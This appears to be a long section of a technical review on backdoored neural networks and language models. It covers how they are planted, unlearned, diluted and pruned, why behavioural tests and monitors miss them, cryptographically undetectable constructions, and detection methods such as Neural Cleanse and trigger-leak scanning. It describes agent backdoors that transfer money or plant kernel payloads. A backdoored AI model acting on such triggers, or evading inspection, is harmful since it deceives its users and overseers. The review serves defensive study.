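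On CIFAR-10, a blended-picture backdoor still succeeded 97.8% of the time after 100 passes of ordinary fine-tuning. Super-fine-tuning reduced that rate to 8.2% in about five minutes on one GPU, and accuracy on clean images was 93.7%. A ten-class network without a backdoor would score about 10% if the test included images of the target class, so little of the backdoor seems to have remained.

The group also took a network with a BadNets backdoor that had been trained on 100 classes of photograph and retrained it on CIFAR-10's ten classes. The attacker's label no longer existed, so they measured what share of triggered images ended up in a single class. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network lowered this share from 94.5% to 22.1% in 100 passes, and super-fine-tuning lowered it to 9.6% in three. In this experiment, the trigger had only a weak tendency to send images to one class after ordinary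 fine-tuning. The Swedish-sign experiment did not measure this.

The paper's title overstates its results. The main tests used a clean copy of the entire training set, which someone who downloads a model may not have. The method still usually worked with 20% of that data. With 10%, or 5,000 images, the blended backdoor kept a success rate of 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate to 0.3 removed the backdoor but lowered clean accuracy from 91.9% to 88.1%. Each attack also poisoned 10% of the images, and Min and colleagues found backdoors easier to remove at that rate than at lower ones.

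### Unlearning one backdoor to remove another

A defender who knows a language model's trigger can train the model to ignore it. In June 2026, Bouger and colleagues published a test of whether this also removes backdoors that the defender does not know about. They used six models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families, and eight backdoors in four pairs:

- switching to French or to German
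- continuing with a positive or a negative description
- writing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE"
- writing in upper case or in lower case

To remove one backdoor, researchers trained the model on 20 batches of web text. They inserted the trigger into 1% of the passages and left the text after it unchanged.

Unlearning one backdoor sometimes suppressed or removed others. In the Llama model with 8 billion weights, unlearning the German, upper-case or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. In the larger Gaperon model, unlearning either of the two language backdoors from pretraining removed the other. But the two fixed-sentence triggers still worked nearly every time after the group unlearned backdoors of other kinds, and unlearning one of the two did not reliably remove the other.

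Bouger and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing changes inside the model. For example, they fed it text with the French trigger and measured how far each component's activations had moved after unlearning the French backdoor. They repeated the measurement after unlearning a different backdoor and added up the differences between the two sets of movements. The smaller the total, the weaker the French backdoor usually was. Its success rate stayed high until the total fell below a certain level, then dropped sharply. This supports the idea that removing one backdoor also weakens another when it changes the model in the same way as removing the other directly. But a defender can't use this measure to check for an unknown backdoor, because it requires text with that backdoor's trigger.

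The test may also have made it easier than it would be in practice for unlearning one backdoor to weaken others. Every main trigger consisted of three rare words, so the model could have learned to ignore any phrase of that form. In one variation, the group replaced the trigger for positive descriptions with ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one, but unlearning the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. The group had picked two backdoors that affected each other only weakly to begin with, so the result doesn't settle whether the similarity of the triggers mattered.

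Unlearning the backdoors barely reduced ordinary performance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the larger Qwen3 model scored 70.0% before the removals and between 69.5% and 69.8% after them. The earlier training that planted the backdoors had lowered the score far more, from 74.7% to 70.0%. This larger drop matters for the defence the group proposes, in which the defender plants backdoors of their own to unlearn them later.

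### Planting a known backdoor first

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, tested this kind of defence on an agent built from Qwen3-8B. The attacker's backdoor made the agent delete files or transfer money, for example, when the user was in Reykjavik or wrote in French. The defender, who did not know this, added a backdoor with a different trigger and action, then unlearned it by training the agent to behave normally when the new trigger appeared.

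In 15 of the group's 115 experiments, the agent did not learn the defender's backdoor. In the other 100, 56 of the original backdoors had disappeared before any unlearning, 15 still worked and 10 partly survived. In the remaining 19, the agent still recognised the original trigger but no longer carried out the original action. In 8 of these, the original trigger set off the defender's action at least half the time.

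Replacing the attacker's backdoor with a defender's could be dangerous. The researchers describe the defender's backdoor as benign, but they drew its actions from the same list as the attacker's, which included changing a password and sending money. A real defender would pick a harmless action, and the experiments do not show whether that would displace the original backdoor equally well.

Unlearning the defender's backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that had survived. In 35 of 40 detailed runs, the original backdoor worked less than 5% of the time afterwards. But many had already stopped working before the unlearning, so this figure overstates its effect. When the defender trained the agent simply to complete the user's task, its success rate on ordinary tasks fell by about 4 percentage points. The untouched model completed only 50% to 69% of these tasks.

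An attacker can make removal harder by planting several backdoors in the same model. When models had two to four, adding the defender's own backdoor erased only 28 of the attacker's 78 (36%). Then unlearning the defender's backdoor cleared the originals in 19 of 21 cases. In a separate test, the defender knew one of the attacker's triggers and unlearned that backdoor directly, which also removed 52 of 60 others in the same models. Unlearning a trigger based on the user's internet address had the least effect on other backdoors, and in one model it left a money-transfer backdoor with a French trigger working every time.

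The researchers also trained the agent to announce each trigger with a phrase such as "Magic location detected!", which may have helped the defender. Triggers of the same type shared a phrase. When the defender's trigger was the same type as the attacker's, the original action never fully survived, probably because the new action took over the shared phrase. A real attacker has no reason to include an announcement.

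The attacker's training examples also affected whether removal worked. Huang and colleagues trained five of the most persistent backdoors again, using examples written by another AI model. The old and new versions both worked every time at first, but the defender's backdoor erased four of the five new ones. Five cases are only weak evidence that small choices by the attacker can decide whether a removal succeeds.

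### Dilution and pruning in language models

A defender with a trusted copy of the original pretrained model can dilute the backdoor. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, fine-tune such a copy on a small amount of clean data and merge it with the suspect model. The simplest way to merge them is a weighted average:

θ_merged = t·θ_clean + (1 − t)·θ_suspect

In the sign classifier with a single score, the backdoor works only if v is greater than 5. If v is 8 in the suspect model and 0 in the clean one, an equal mixture has v = 4. A stop sign with the sticker then scores −5 + 4 = −1, so the classifier labels it correctly. Averaging barely changes the weights for ordinary features because they are similar in both models. In their main tests, the group averaged the weights along an arc instead of a straight line. They also added dictionary definitions of key words to each prompt to reduce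 the trigger's influence, but the definitions did little on their own.

In tests that asked models to classify film reviews or emotions, *Lethe* reduced the success rate of every attack to below 7%. One attack on Llama-2 required several trigger words in different parts of the prompt. Its success rate on film reviews stayed at 100% after ordinary fine-tuning but fell to 6.6% with *Lethe*. Fine-pruning was less effective than it had been in the image networks, leaving success rates between 14% and 54% across the classification attacks on Llama-2. *Lethe* was weaker against an attack that spread its trigger over several turns of a conversation, which still worked 16% of the time in a DeepSeek model.

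The group also tested *Lethe* against an attacker who prepared for the merger by training a clean model and subtracting it from the backdoored one. This attack succeeded 9% to 15% of the time after *Lethe*, compared with 3% for the unprepared version in Llama-2. Clean performance usually changed little, though in one conversation test on the DeepSeek model it fell from 93% to 79%. *Lethe* also depends on the pretrained model being clean. If the backdoor came from pretraining, both models would contain it, and so would any average of them.

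*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no clean copy of the model. The method searches for a string that makes the model answer harmful requests, then compares activations with and without it. Unlike Fine-Pruning, it weakens the neurons whose activations change most when the string is present, about 0.1% of the total. Across five models and four attacks, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to about 3%, and the models kept about 97% of their ordinary performance. In a Llama-2 model with 70 billion weights, the success rate fell from 57% to 7%. The method covers only backdoors that unlock harmful answers, so it would not find one that makes an agent transfer money in response to a harmless request.

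### Does a removed backdoor leave traces?

Part of a backdoor may remain in a network's weights after its trigger stops working. Sha and colleagues tested how easily an attacker could restore a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10. After they had reduced its success rate from 95.4% to 7.3%, two passes through data with 10% poison raised it to 93.5%. A network that had never had the backdoor needed seven passes to reach a similar level. The faster relearning suggests that some of the original backdoor was still there. Backdoors were also easy to restore after the other defences they tried. The attacker had to train the network on poisoned data again, so this is not evidence that a removed backdoor can return by itself.

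Huang and colleagues saw more direct signs of this in their agents. In some runs, they trained the agent to acknowledge the defender's trigger and decline the harmful action. The agent then recognised the trigger every time but almost never carried out the action. In another agent, they estimated which words the intermediate layers were promoting. After the removal, the agent behaved normally when the attacker's trigger appeared, but words related to the trigger were still among the ten most strongly promoted in some layers. They showed this for only one example and did not test whether ordinary training could reconnect the trigger to its action.

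### What can a user check afterwards?

A user without the trigger can measure how much clean accuracy a removal method sacrifices, but not whether it removed a backdoor. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem with pruning. Clean accuracy stays nearly flat while the backdoor stops working, so the user can't tell when to stop. The safest course is to keep pruning until accuracy drops, which may reduce accuracy more than necessary, or for no benefit if the network had no backdoor.

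Some defences also rely on information that only the researchers had. Li and colleagues accepted a string as a trigger if it worked at least 90% as often as the attacker's real one. A user would have to guess that threshold. If the user could reconstruct the trigger, they could instead test it before and after the removal.

Another option is to plant a few test backdoors, apply the defence and see whether they disappear. This would expose a defence that doesn't work at all, but success would be evidence only about similar backdoors. A user who removed a test backdoor that makes the model switch to French would learn little about whether the defence removes one that makes it write a fixed sentence. An attacker who knew the usual tests could also design a backdoor to differ from the test backdoors.

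In principle, a user can remove any backdoor by adding enough random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues point out that adding that much noise is equivalent to training from scratch. The user would also lose everything the pretrained model had learned.

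## Why inspect the weights before deployment?

Inspecting a model's weights may reveal a backdoor even if the user doesn't know its trigger. This matters most when the user doesn't trust the model's publisher or training data, because other precautions can miss the backdoor. A signature shows who published a file but not how the model behaves, ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, and monitoring may catch the trigger only after an attack has begun. Inspection doesn't guarantee detection either, because cryptographers have designed backdoors that nobody can efficiently detect even with full access to the weights. Their proofs cover only a few kinds of network, however.

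### Trusting the source

Gu and colleagues surveyed the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular repository of pretrained models in 2017. It was a wiki page that listed 39 models, mostly for recognising images. Each entry could include the web address of the weights and a hash, which lets users check that they received the file the entry describes.

The survey found 22 entries without a hash. For another model, Network in Network, the listed hash did not match the file. The model had 49 stars and 24 comments, but none of the comments mentioned the mismatch. The researchers suspected that the model's author had updated the weights and forgotten to update the hash. The mismatch is therefore not a sign of an attack, but the fact that nobody mentioned it suggests that users would have missed one.

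Even a matching hash would have been weak evidence, because an attacker could edit the wiki to link to a backdoored model and list that model's hash. Gu and colleagues therefore recommended that repositories require digital signatures. A publisher signs a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the check succeeds, the file is exactly the one the key's owner signed.

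A signature stops outsiders from swapping the file, if users know which public key belongs to the publisher. It does not stop a publisher from planting a backdoor before signing, or help an honest publisher whose training data someone else poisoned. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes this as a gap between authenticating a model's source and establishing how the model behaves.

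Sharing models has since become much easier. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, note that anyone can publish a model on the repository Hugging Face without restriction. A developer can download it with a single command. In the workflow that Tanveer describes, the developer may then connect it to tools without screening its weights.

Existing security software mostly looks for malware that comes with a model and can run when someone loads it. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* cites a study by the security company JFrog, which found malicious code in 400 of more than a million models on Hugging Face. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, so code scanners and inventories of software components are poorly suited to finding it.

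According to Digital Trends, Katie Paxton-Fear of the software security company Semgrep showed in July 2026 how cheaply someone can produce a malicious model. Paxton-Fear first fine-tuned an open-weight model to swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. Ten poisoned examples were then enough to make a model reliably write code with a flaw that lets attackers run commands on someone else's machine. The process took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones.

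Digital Trends calls the result a backdoor but mentions no trigger. A French report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes hidden behaviours that appear only under specific conditions. Whether or not the model has a trigger, the demonstration is evidence of what such a model costs to make, but not of how many people would download it.

Semgrep has also argued that model weights can't be effectively inspected. In reply, flyingpenguin's blog post *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* points out that a malicious fine-tuned version is a new file with a new hash, so users who accept only the original release's hash are safe from it. But checking the hash doesn't help someone who wants an adapted version from a publisher they don't know.

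The post also suggests retraining the model independently from a verified copy of its data, which is a stronger check. Programmers use a similar method to detect tampered compilers, the programs that turn source code into software. They build the compiler in a second, independent way and compare the results. Retraining a large model would be very expensive, and it is possible only if the data are public. It also cannot expose poisoned data, because the retrained model would probably learn the same backdoor.

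### Testing the model's behaviour

A user who can't rely on the source can still test the model, as the user in the BadNets paper did with validation images. But more tests of that kind add little assurance against a backdoor, because the trigger may never occur in ordinary data. If a model makes no mistakes on 10,000 randomly chosen inputs, the user can be 95% confident that its error rate on such inputs is below about 3 in 10,000, but that bound doesn't apply to inputs an attacker chooses.

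Guessing the trigger is hopeless if it is an arbitrary string. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible five-token triggers is

100,000⁵ = 10²⁵

Testing every possible trigger at a billion per second would take 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. Some backdoors respond to partly correct triggers, which makes the search easier, but blind guessing would still be impractical.

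Comparing the model's outputs with those of a trusted version has the same weakness. Tanveer altered about 5,600 of the 2.78 billion weights (0.0002%) in Phi-2, a language model, so that a trigger made it produce a chosen word. The process took 332 seconds. On eight ordinary prompts, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's at every position tested. Eight prompts are a very small test, but a much larger one could also miss the backdoor if none of its prompts contained the trigger.

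A trigger can also be an ordinary situation. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, from the security company AISLE, describes how a researcher fine-tuned backdoors into five open-weight models. The models behaved normally on every task tested outside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, but inserted a potentially malicious payload every time they were asked to change a kernel file. A tester could easily set off this backdoor, but would have to think of trying kernel files and then recognise the payload among otherwise normal changes.

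Behavioural tests work best when the tester can guess what an attacker would want. The owner of a sign reader can photograph signs with stickers on them, and a company can test a coding agent on its most sensitive repositories. Behavioural tests may also expose a careless attack, such as the BadNets attack that lowered a sign network's accuracy on clean speed limit signs by 12 percentage points. But they cannot rule out a backdoor with a trigger that nobody thought to try.

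### Watching the model in use

The main argument for monitoring a running system is that defenders don't have to guess the trigger, because the attacker eventually supplies it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two changes that a monitor could look for inside a backdoored language model. The model concentrates on the trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output often becomes much more predictable.

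Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, can do very well in experiments. The flyingpenguin post cites Anthropic's probes, which scored above 99% AUROC when tested on models that Anthropic had backdoored itself. AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so it does not measure how many false alarms a user should expect.

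Suppose a monitor catches 99% of requests that contain a trigger and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If one request in a million contains the trigger, the monitor raises about 10,000 false alarms for every trigger it catches. A company could automatically send flagged requests to another model, but its staff could hardly investigate them all.

Filtering inputs can be simpler than inspecting the weights, since a defender who knows that the trigger is a particular word can block it. Kaneko points out that filtering fails when the trigger is a general pattern, such as a writing style, because the attacker can keep producing new examples. The defender then has to work out the rule that the model uses to recognise the trigger.

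Another kind of filter disrupts small triggers without detecting them. The user adds random noise to an input many times, runs the classifier on each copy and averages the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this makes the classifier respond almost identically to inputs that differ by much less than the noise. If the correct answers also vary smoothly from one input to the next, the averaging reduces accuracy only slightly. But an attacker who knows the amount of noise can choose a larger trigger. A yellow square on a stop sign changes many pixels by a large amount, and enough noise to hide it might also make the sign hard to read.

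Users of an agent can limit the damage from a backdoor without finding it. Tanveer stresses that a model's request to use a tool is only text until the surrounding software carries it out. That software can refuse to send files to unknown addresses or require a person to approve payments. These limits help against both backdoors and ordinary mistakes, but they do not stop an agent from misusing a permission it needs for its work.

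Monitoring also leaves little time to respond. If a car's sign reader receives its first triggered input at a junction, a correct alarm helps only if the car can immediately switch to a safer system. A user who finds the backdoor before deployment can choose another model.

### What access to the weights adds

In the sign classifier with a single score, s = w·x + v·t, an inspector with the weights can read that v is 8, which a tester with only clean photographs would never learn. A real network has no weight labelled "sticker", but an inspector with its weights can use gradients to search for changes to an input that would push the model towards a suspicious answer, instead of trying triggers at random.

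An inspector can also observe the network's activations. In 2017, Gu and colleagues suggested looking for parts of a network that never activate on validation data and examining what those parts do. They expected this to be difficult because researchers could not easily explain how a trained network reaches its answers.

If a trusted copy exists, the inspector can subtract its weights from the suspect model's. With Tanveer's altered Phi-2, the result would be zero except in the few thousand altered positions. The inspector would then know that somebody had changed the model, though not necessarily why. After full fine-tuning, nearly all the weights may differ, so the comparison is much harder to interpret.

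A customer who can only send requests to a model on somebody else's servers can't inspect its weights and has to trust any inspection the provider does. The flyingpenguin post adds that a provider can replace the model without telling its customers, so last week's test may not apply to today's model. Open weights therefore make it easier for outsiders to audit a model, though they also make it easier for attackers to alter one.

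The best time for a first inspection is before anyone uses the model, when the inspector can spend days on a single file. Choudhary and colleagues note that a repository could reject a bad model before offering it for download. After the inspection, the user should record the file's hash and deploy only that file, because the inspection provides no evidence about later versions.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so the user needs to inspect the model again afterwards. The fine-tuning data may itself be poisoned. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues discuss both poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints as ways to make coding agents run malicious code in *Trained to betray* (2026). Fine-tuning can also complete or strengthen a backdoor that was already there. The model with the latent backdoor of Yao and colleagues could not output the target class until the victim added that class, and the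 pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues became effective only after the model had learned to act as an agent. Inspecting only the downloaded file could miss both backdoors.

An inspection rarely gives a clear yes or no. Tanveer's own scanner labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". A user who rejected every model with a warning would have rejected all of them, so a warning needs further investigation.

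### A backdoor that no test can trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that testing a model's inputs and outputs can completely fail to reveal a backdoor. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to be able to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

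The construction uses a digital signature. The company treats one part of the application as a message m and the minor details as a possible signature σ. It then adds a signature checker to the honest classifier h:

- If σ is a valid signature of m, the new classifier gives the company's chosen answer.
- Otherwise, it gives the same answer as h.

The company has the secret key, so it can calculate the right details for any application. The two classifiers disagree only on applications that contain a valid signature, so anyone who found such an application without the key would have forged a signature. A secure signature scheme makes forgery infeasible, so no efficient test can find one of these applications. This holds even if the tester can query the honest classifier for comparison, which a real bank could not do.

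The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, exist. It does not depend on any particular signature scheme, so a weakness in one scheme would not refute it. The backdoor works with any classifier, and seeing earlier triggered applications does not help anyone create a new one.

This theorem strengthens the case for inspecting the weights, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the signature checker from someone who has access to them. An inspector who recognised the checker could even use it to filter inputs, since checking a signature requires only the public key. But they would have to recognise it from its structure, because nobody without the secret key can efficiently reconstruct a working trigger, even with the weights.

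*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) reports a working version for image classifiers. Its main drawback is that decoding the message and signature takes a lot of computation. The checker runs alongside the original network, so a user who specified an ordinary architecture might notice the extra parts.

### A backdoor hidden in the weights

The same 2022 paper gives a narrower construction that hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to a classifier with one hidden layer, in which the first weights are random and training changes only the output weights:

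h(x) = sign(w₁cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …)

Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers, each bᵢ is a random shift, and each wᵢ is a trained weight. An honest trainer draws the numbers in each gᵢ from a normal distribution. The attacker draws them from a distribution that looks the same but is chosen so that, for a secret list of numbers k, every product gᵢ·k is close to a whole number plus one half.

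Adding k to an input therefore shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. Suppose three cosines are −0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, with output weights of 1, 2 and 1. The total is −0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.7, and the bank refuses the loan. If the applicant adds k, which works for every application, the total becomes about 0.7 and the bank approves the loan.

To find the backdoor, an inspector would have to distinguish the attacker's random numbers from honestly generated ones. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an efficient way to do this would also solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The security of post-quantum cryptography depends on such problems being hard. The researchers also give a similar construction for random ReLU networks with one hidden layer, assuming that it is infeasible to find a hidden group of mutually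 connected points in a large random graph.

The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data, a client would still receive a backdoored model unless the client also controlled the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest methods for this, such as having several independent servers generate the numbers together. These methods suit a client who only rents computing power, but they are much harder to apply when the supplier also decides how to train the model.

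The secret k is hard to detect, but it gives its owner no advantage over other attackers. Anyone who sees an application before and after the change can calculate k and reuse it. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that an outsider can efficiently find more powerful manipulations of the lattice-based classifier without knowing k.

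### Do these proofs apply to trained networks?

The proofs do not apply directly to the image classifiers and language models that people usually download, because training has changed their first layers, which are no longer just random numbers. An inspector also has no exact description of what weights without a backdoor should look like, so researchers must first decide what a backdoored model should be indistinguishable from.

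Choudhary and colleagues add random noise to some of a trained network's weights. They prove that if the network is confident enough in its answers, the noise changes none of them, so the noisy network is as clean as the original. They then hide a weak backdoor signal in the same noise and prove that any efficient way to tell the two noisy networks apart would also solve a problem that researchers believe is infeasible.

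Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the clean reference is artificial, since ordinary training does not produce weights with this noise. Choudhary and colleagues reply in effect that a sound detector must accept any network that behaves cleanly, however odd its weights. The proof rules out a perfect detector of this backdoor, but a repository might still reject models with unexplained noise, even though it would lose some harmless ones.

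The theorem guarantees that a detector's advantage over guessing shrinks towards zero as layers become wider, but it does not bound that advantage for a layer of ordinary size. In experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to being right 56% of the time when half the models are backdoored. The attack lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, which a user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice.

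Eggen and colleagues avoid the artificial reference by strengthening a direction the network already uses to tell two classes apart. They tested this on two common kinds of image network, ResNet and Vision Transformer. They only conjecture that the change is undetectable, and they assume that the inspector has no clean model for comparison. An inspector who had one could see that the output layer had changed.

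Bogdanov and colleagues prove a stronger form of undetectability for deep networks, in which even unlimited computing power gives a detector only a small advantage. The proof requires restrictive conditions: the first layer must be random and stay frozen, the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. Unusually for a backdoor, adding the secret pattern changes the input considerably but barely changes the output, so a system might treat two very different images as a match.

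Another group's construction covers general networks and language models, but it relies on a cryptographic method for disguising programs that is far too inefficient to use in practice. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, even its models without a backdoor must contain disguised programs, so it also provides little evidence about models from ordinary training.

These results mainly concern a malicious publisher who can choose the weights or random numbers. Someone who only poisons data has less control, and Goldwasser and colleagues expected data poisoning to leave detectable traces. Consistent with this, Kaneko proved that poisoned labels cannot install a cryptographic checker. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, an attacker and a defender with the same number of labelled examples either both learned the secret rule or both failed.

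That proof is less helpful before deployment, because it assumes the defender already has examples labelled as triggered or not. Defenders usually get these from adversarial testing or after an incident. With a newly downloaded model, they would first have to find the trigger, and neither the proof nor access to the weights ensures that they can.

### What official texts ask for

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) wrote NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, to establish a common language for attacks and defences and to inform later standards and practice guides. It does not require anyone to inspect a model. OECD's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a short entry in a policy database, summarises the taxonomy's scope as the stages at which attacks occur, attackers' goals, knowledge and capabilities, and methods of mitigation.

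In a separate presentation, Vassilev warned that open models "open the door to backdoor poisoning attacks" and that poisoning about 0.001% of the data can be enough. But in the 250-document experiment, the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the data.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. It requires them to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and model poisoning. The article defines model poisoning as the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", which fits a backdoored model that a developer downloads and fine-tunes.

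Article 15 does not require weight inspection or any other particular test. The measures must suit the circumstances and the risks, so a developer might rely on inspection for a model from an unknown publisher and on secure data handling for one trained in-house. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) examines the separate requirements in Article 55 for general-purpose models with systemic risk. A developer who builds a high-risk system on a model available only through a provider's servers cannot inspect the weights and would need evidence from the provider instead.

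## What has inspection of models found so far?

Inspection has found many backdoors that researchers planted as tests, mostly ones with a small, fixed trigger and a predictable result. It works best on image classifiers with few classes and on language models that have memorised their poisoned training examples. No method has found every kind of backdoor, and several of the best results depend on things a user of a downloaded model may not have, such as a clean version of the same model.

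### Searching for an image classifier's trigger

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches, for each class, for the smallest single change that makes a model assign every image to that class. If one class needs an unusually small change, that suggests a backdoor. In a clean digit classifier, a change that makes the model label every image an 8 has to be large, because it must outweigh whatever digit the image shows. In a BadNet with 8 as its target, a few bright pixels in the corner are enough.

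They describe a change by a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for each pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

new pixel = (1 − m) × old pixel + m × Δ

Where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it completely. For each class y, gradient descent looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

average loss(y, f(x with m and Δ)) + λ · Σ|m|

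The average runs over a set of clean images x. The first term is low when the network f gives the changed images the label y. The second term is the total size of the mask, and λ sets how much size matters. The network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose the search on a digit classifier gives these mask sizes, in pixels:

| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
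| Mask size | 62 | 55 | 70 | 58 | 66 | 64 | 73 | 60 | 15 | 68 |
| Distance from the median | 1 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 10 | 3 | 48 | 5 |

The median size is 63 and the median distance from it is 5. As *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains, Neural Cleanse multiplies the median distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index for the digit 8 is then

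48 / (1.4826 × 5) ≈ 6.5

An index above 2 counts as a sign of a backdoor, so the inspector would suspect that 8 is the attacker's target. In one real traffic-sign network with a backdoor, the median mask size was 64.5, while the target class had a mask size of 16.1 and an index of 3.65.

The search also produces an estimate of the trigger, which the inspector can test on other images. The estimate may be smaller than the real trigger or look different from it, because the search stops at the smallest change that works.

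Neural Cleanse is designed to find a small trigger that sends images to one target class, in a model where most classes are clean. The search is poorly suited to two BadNets attacks: the untargeted attack, which has no single target class, and the all-to-all attack, which sends stamped digits to all ten classes. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could make a trigger work only on certain classes of image. Finding such a trigger requires a modified search.

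*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss even the kind of patch it was designed to find. It can also find a convincing trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. In one CIFAR-10 network, the reconstructed "trigger" for the airplane class looked like an airplane, so the airplane label was reasonable.

Neural Cleanse cannot run on many pretrained models because they have no classes to search. *BadEncoder* (2021) describes a backdoor in one such model, an image encoder, which turns photographs into features for other people's classifiers. When the researchers ran Neural Cleanse on classifiers built from the backdoored encoder, the anomaly index was always below 2, so it missed the backdoor.

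### Learning what backdoored weights look like

An inspector can also train a classifier to label whole networks as clean or backdoored. Hossain and Oates (2022), in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, trained 450 small networks to recognize digits, half of them with a backdoor that made them read a 0 with a white square in the corner as a 9. They reduced each network's weights to a few numbers, trained their classifier on 400 networks and tested it on the other 50. It had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with about 0.8 for Neural Cleanse, where a perfect detector would score 1.

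This comparison favoured the trained classifier. All the backdoored networks had the same architecture, trigger and target, so the classifier had been trained on about 200 examples of the backdoor it had to find. Neural Cleanse looks for a change that works on every class, but the attack had poisoned only zeros.

TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA, provided more varied tests by publishing large sets of clean and backdoored models on which teams could develop and compare detectors. On 144 of its object-detection models, Hossain and Oates's classifier scored 0.89 and a rival method scored 0.81, but the margins of error overlapped.

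The TrojAI programme put more emphasis on removing backdoors in its later stages. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) credits it with datasets that have become a standard in AI safety research, but concludes that detection and removal are difficult enough to need continued work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) quotes the programme's finding that weight analysis works best on smaller models with reference sets and "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures".

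Language models show the same decline. Khilar cites detectors of this kind for LoRA updates. Their AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion (guessing would give 0.5). One such detector also needed 400 clean and 100 poisoned updates for every base model, which few users could collect.

### Why the image method does not scale to language models

Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, and a language model has a class for every token it can produce. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that modern vocabularies often exceed 32,000 tokens. At one minute per search, a digit classifier would take ten minutes, and a language model with 32,000 tokens would take about 22 days. The output an attacker wants is also usually longer than one token. A vocabulary of that size allows about 3 × 10²² outputs of five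 tokens, far too many to search one by one.

Triggers are also harder to find in text than in images. Gradient descent can improve an image trigger in small steps because a pixel's brightness can change slightly. A text search has to swap whole tokens, and the gradient only roughly indicates which swap will help. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover hidden triggers, gradient-based methods had a recall of about 0.16 on one language model. According to Khilar, the organisers found this comparable to sampling random sentences.

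### Making the model leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, avoid most of this search by taking candidate triggers from the model's own memory. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and the group found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more precisely than clean ones. Their scanner, published in February 2026, has four steps:

1. Make the model write out training text. Chat models learn from conversations in which a marker opens each user's turn. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, which often produces a memorised example. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
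2. Look for recurring strings. The scanner groups similar outputs and keeps short character sequences that occur in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and takes those from the largest group.
3. Score the candidates. The scanner cuts the strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, places each piece in front of a few ordinary questions and measures how the model's internal activity and output change.
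4. Test the ten best candidates. The scanner compares the model's answers to other questions with and without each candidate.

The score in the third step is an average over the questions:

L = γ · L_attention + δ · L_entropy + ζ · L_divergence

A low score is suspicious, and the constants γ, δ and ζ weight the three parts.

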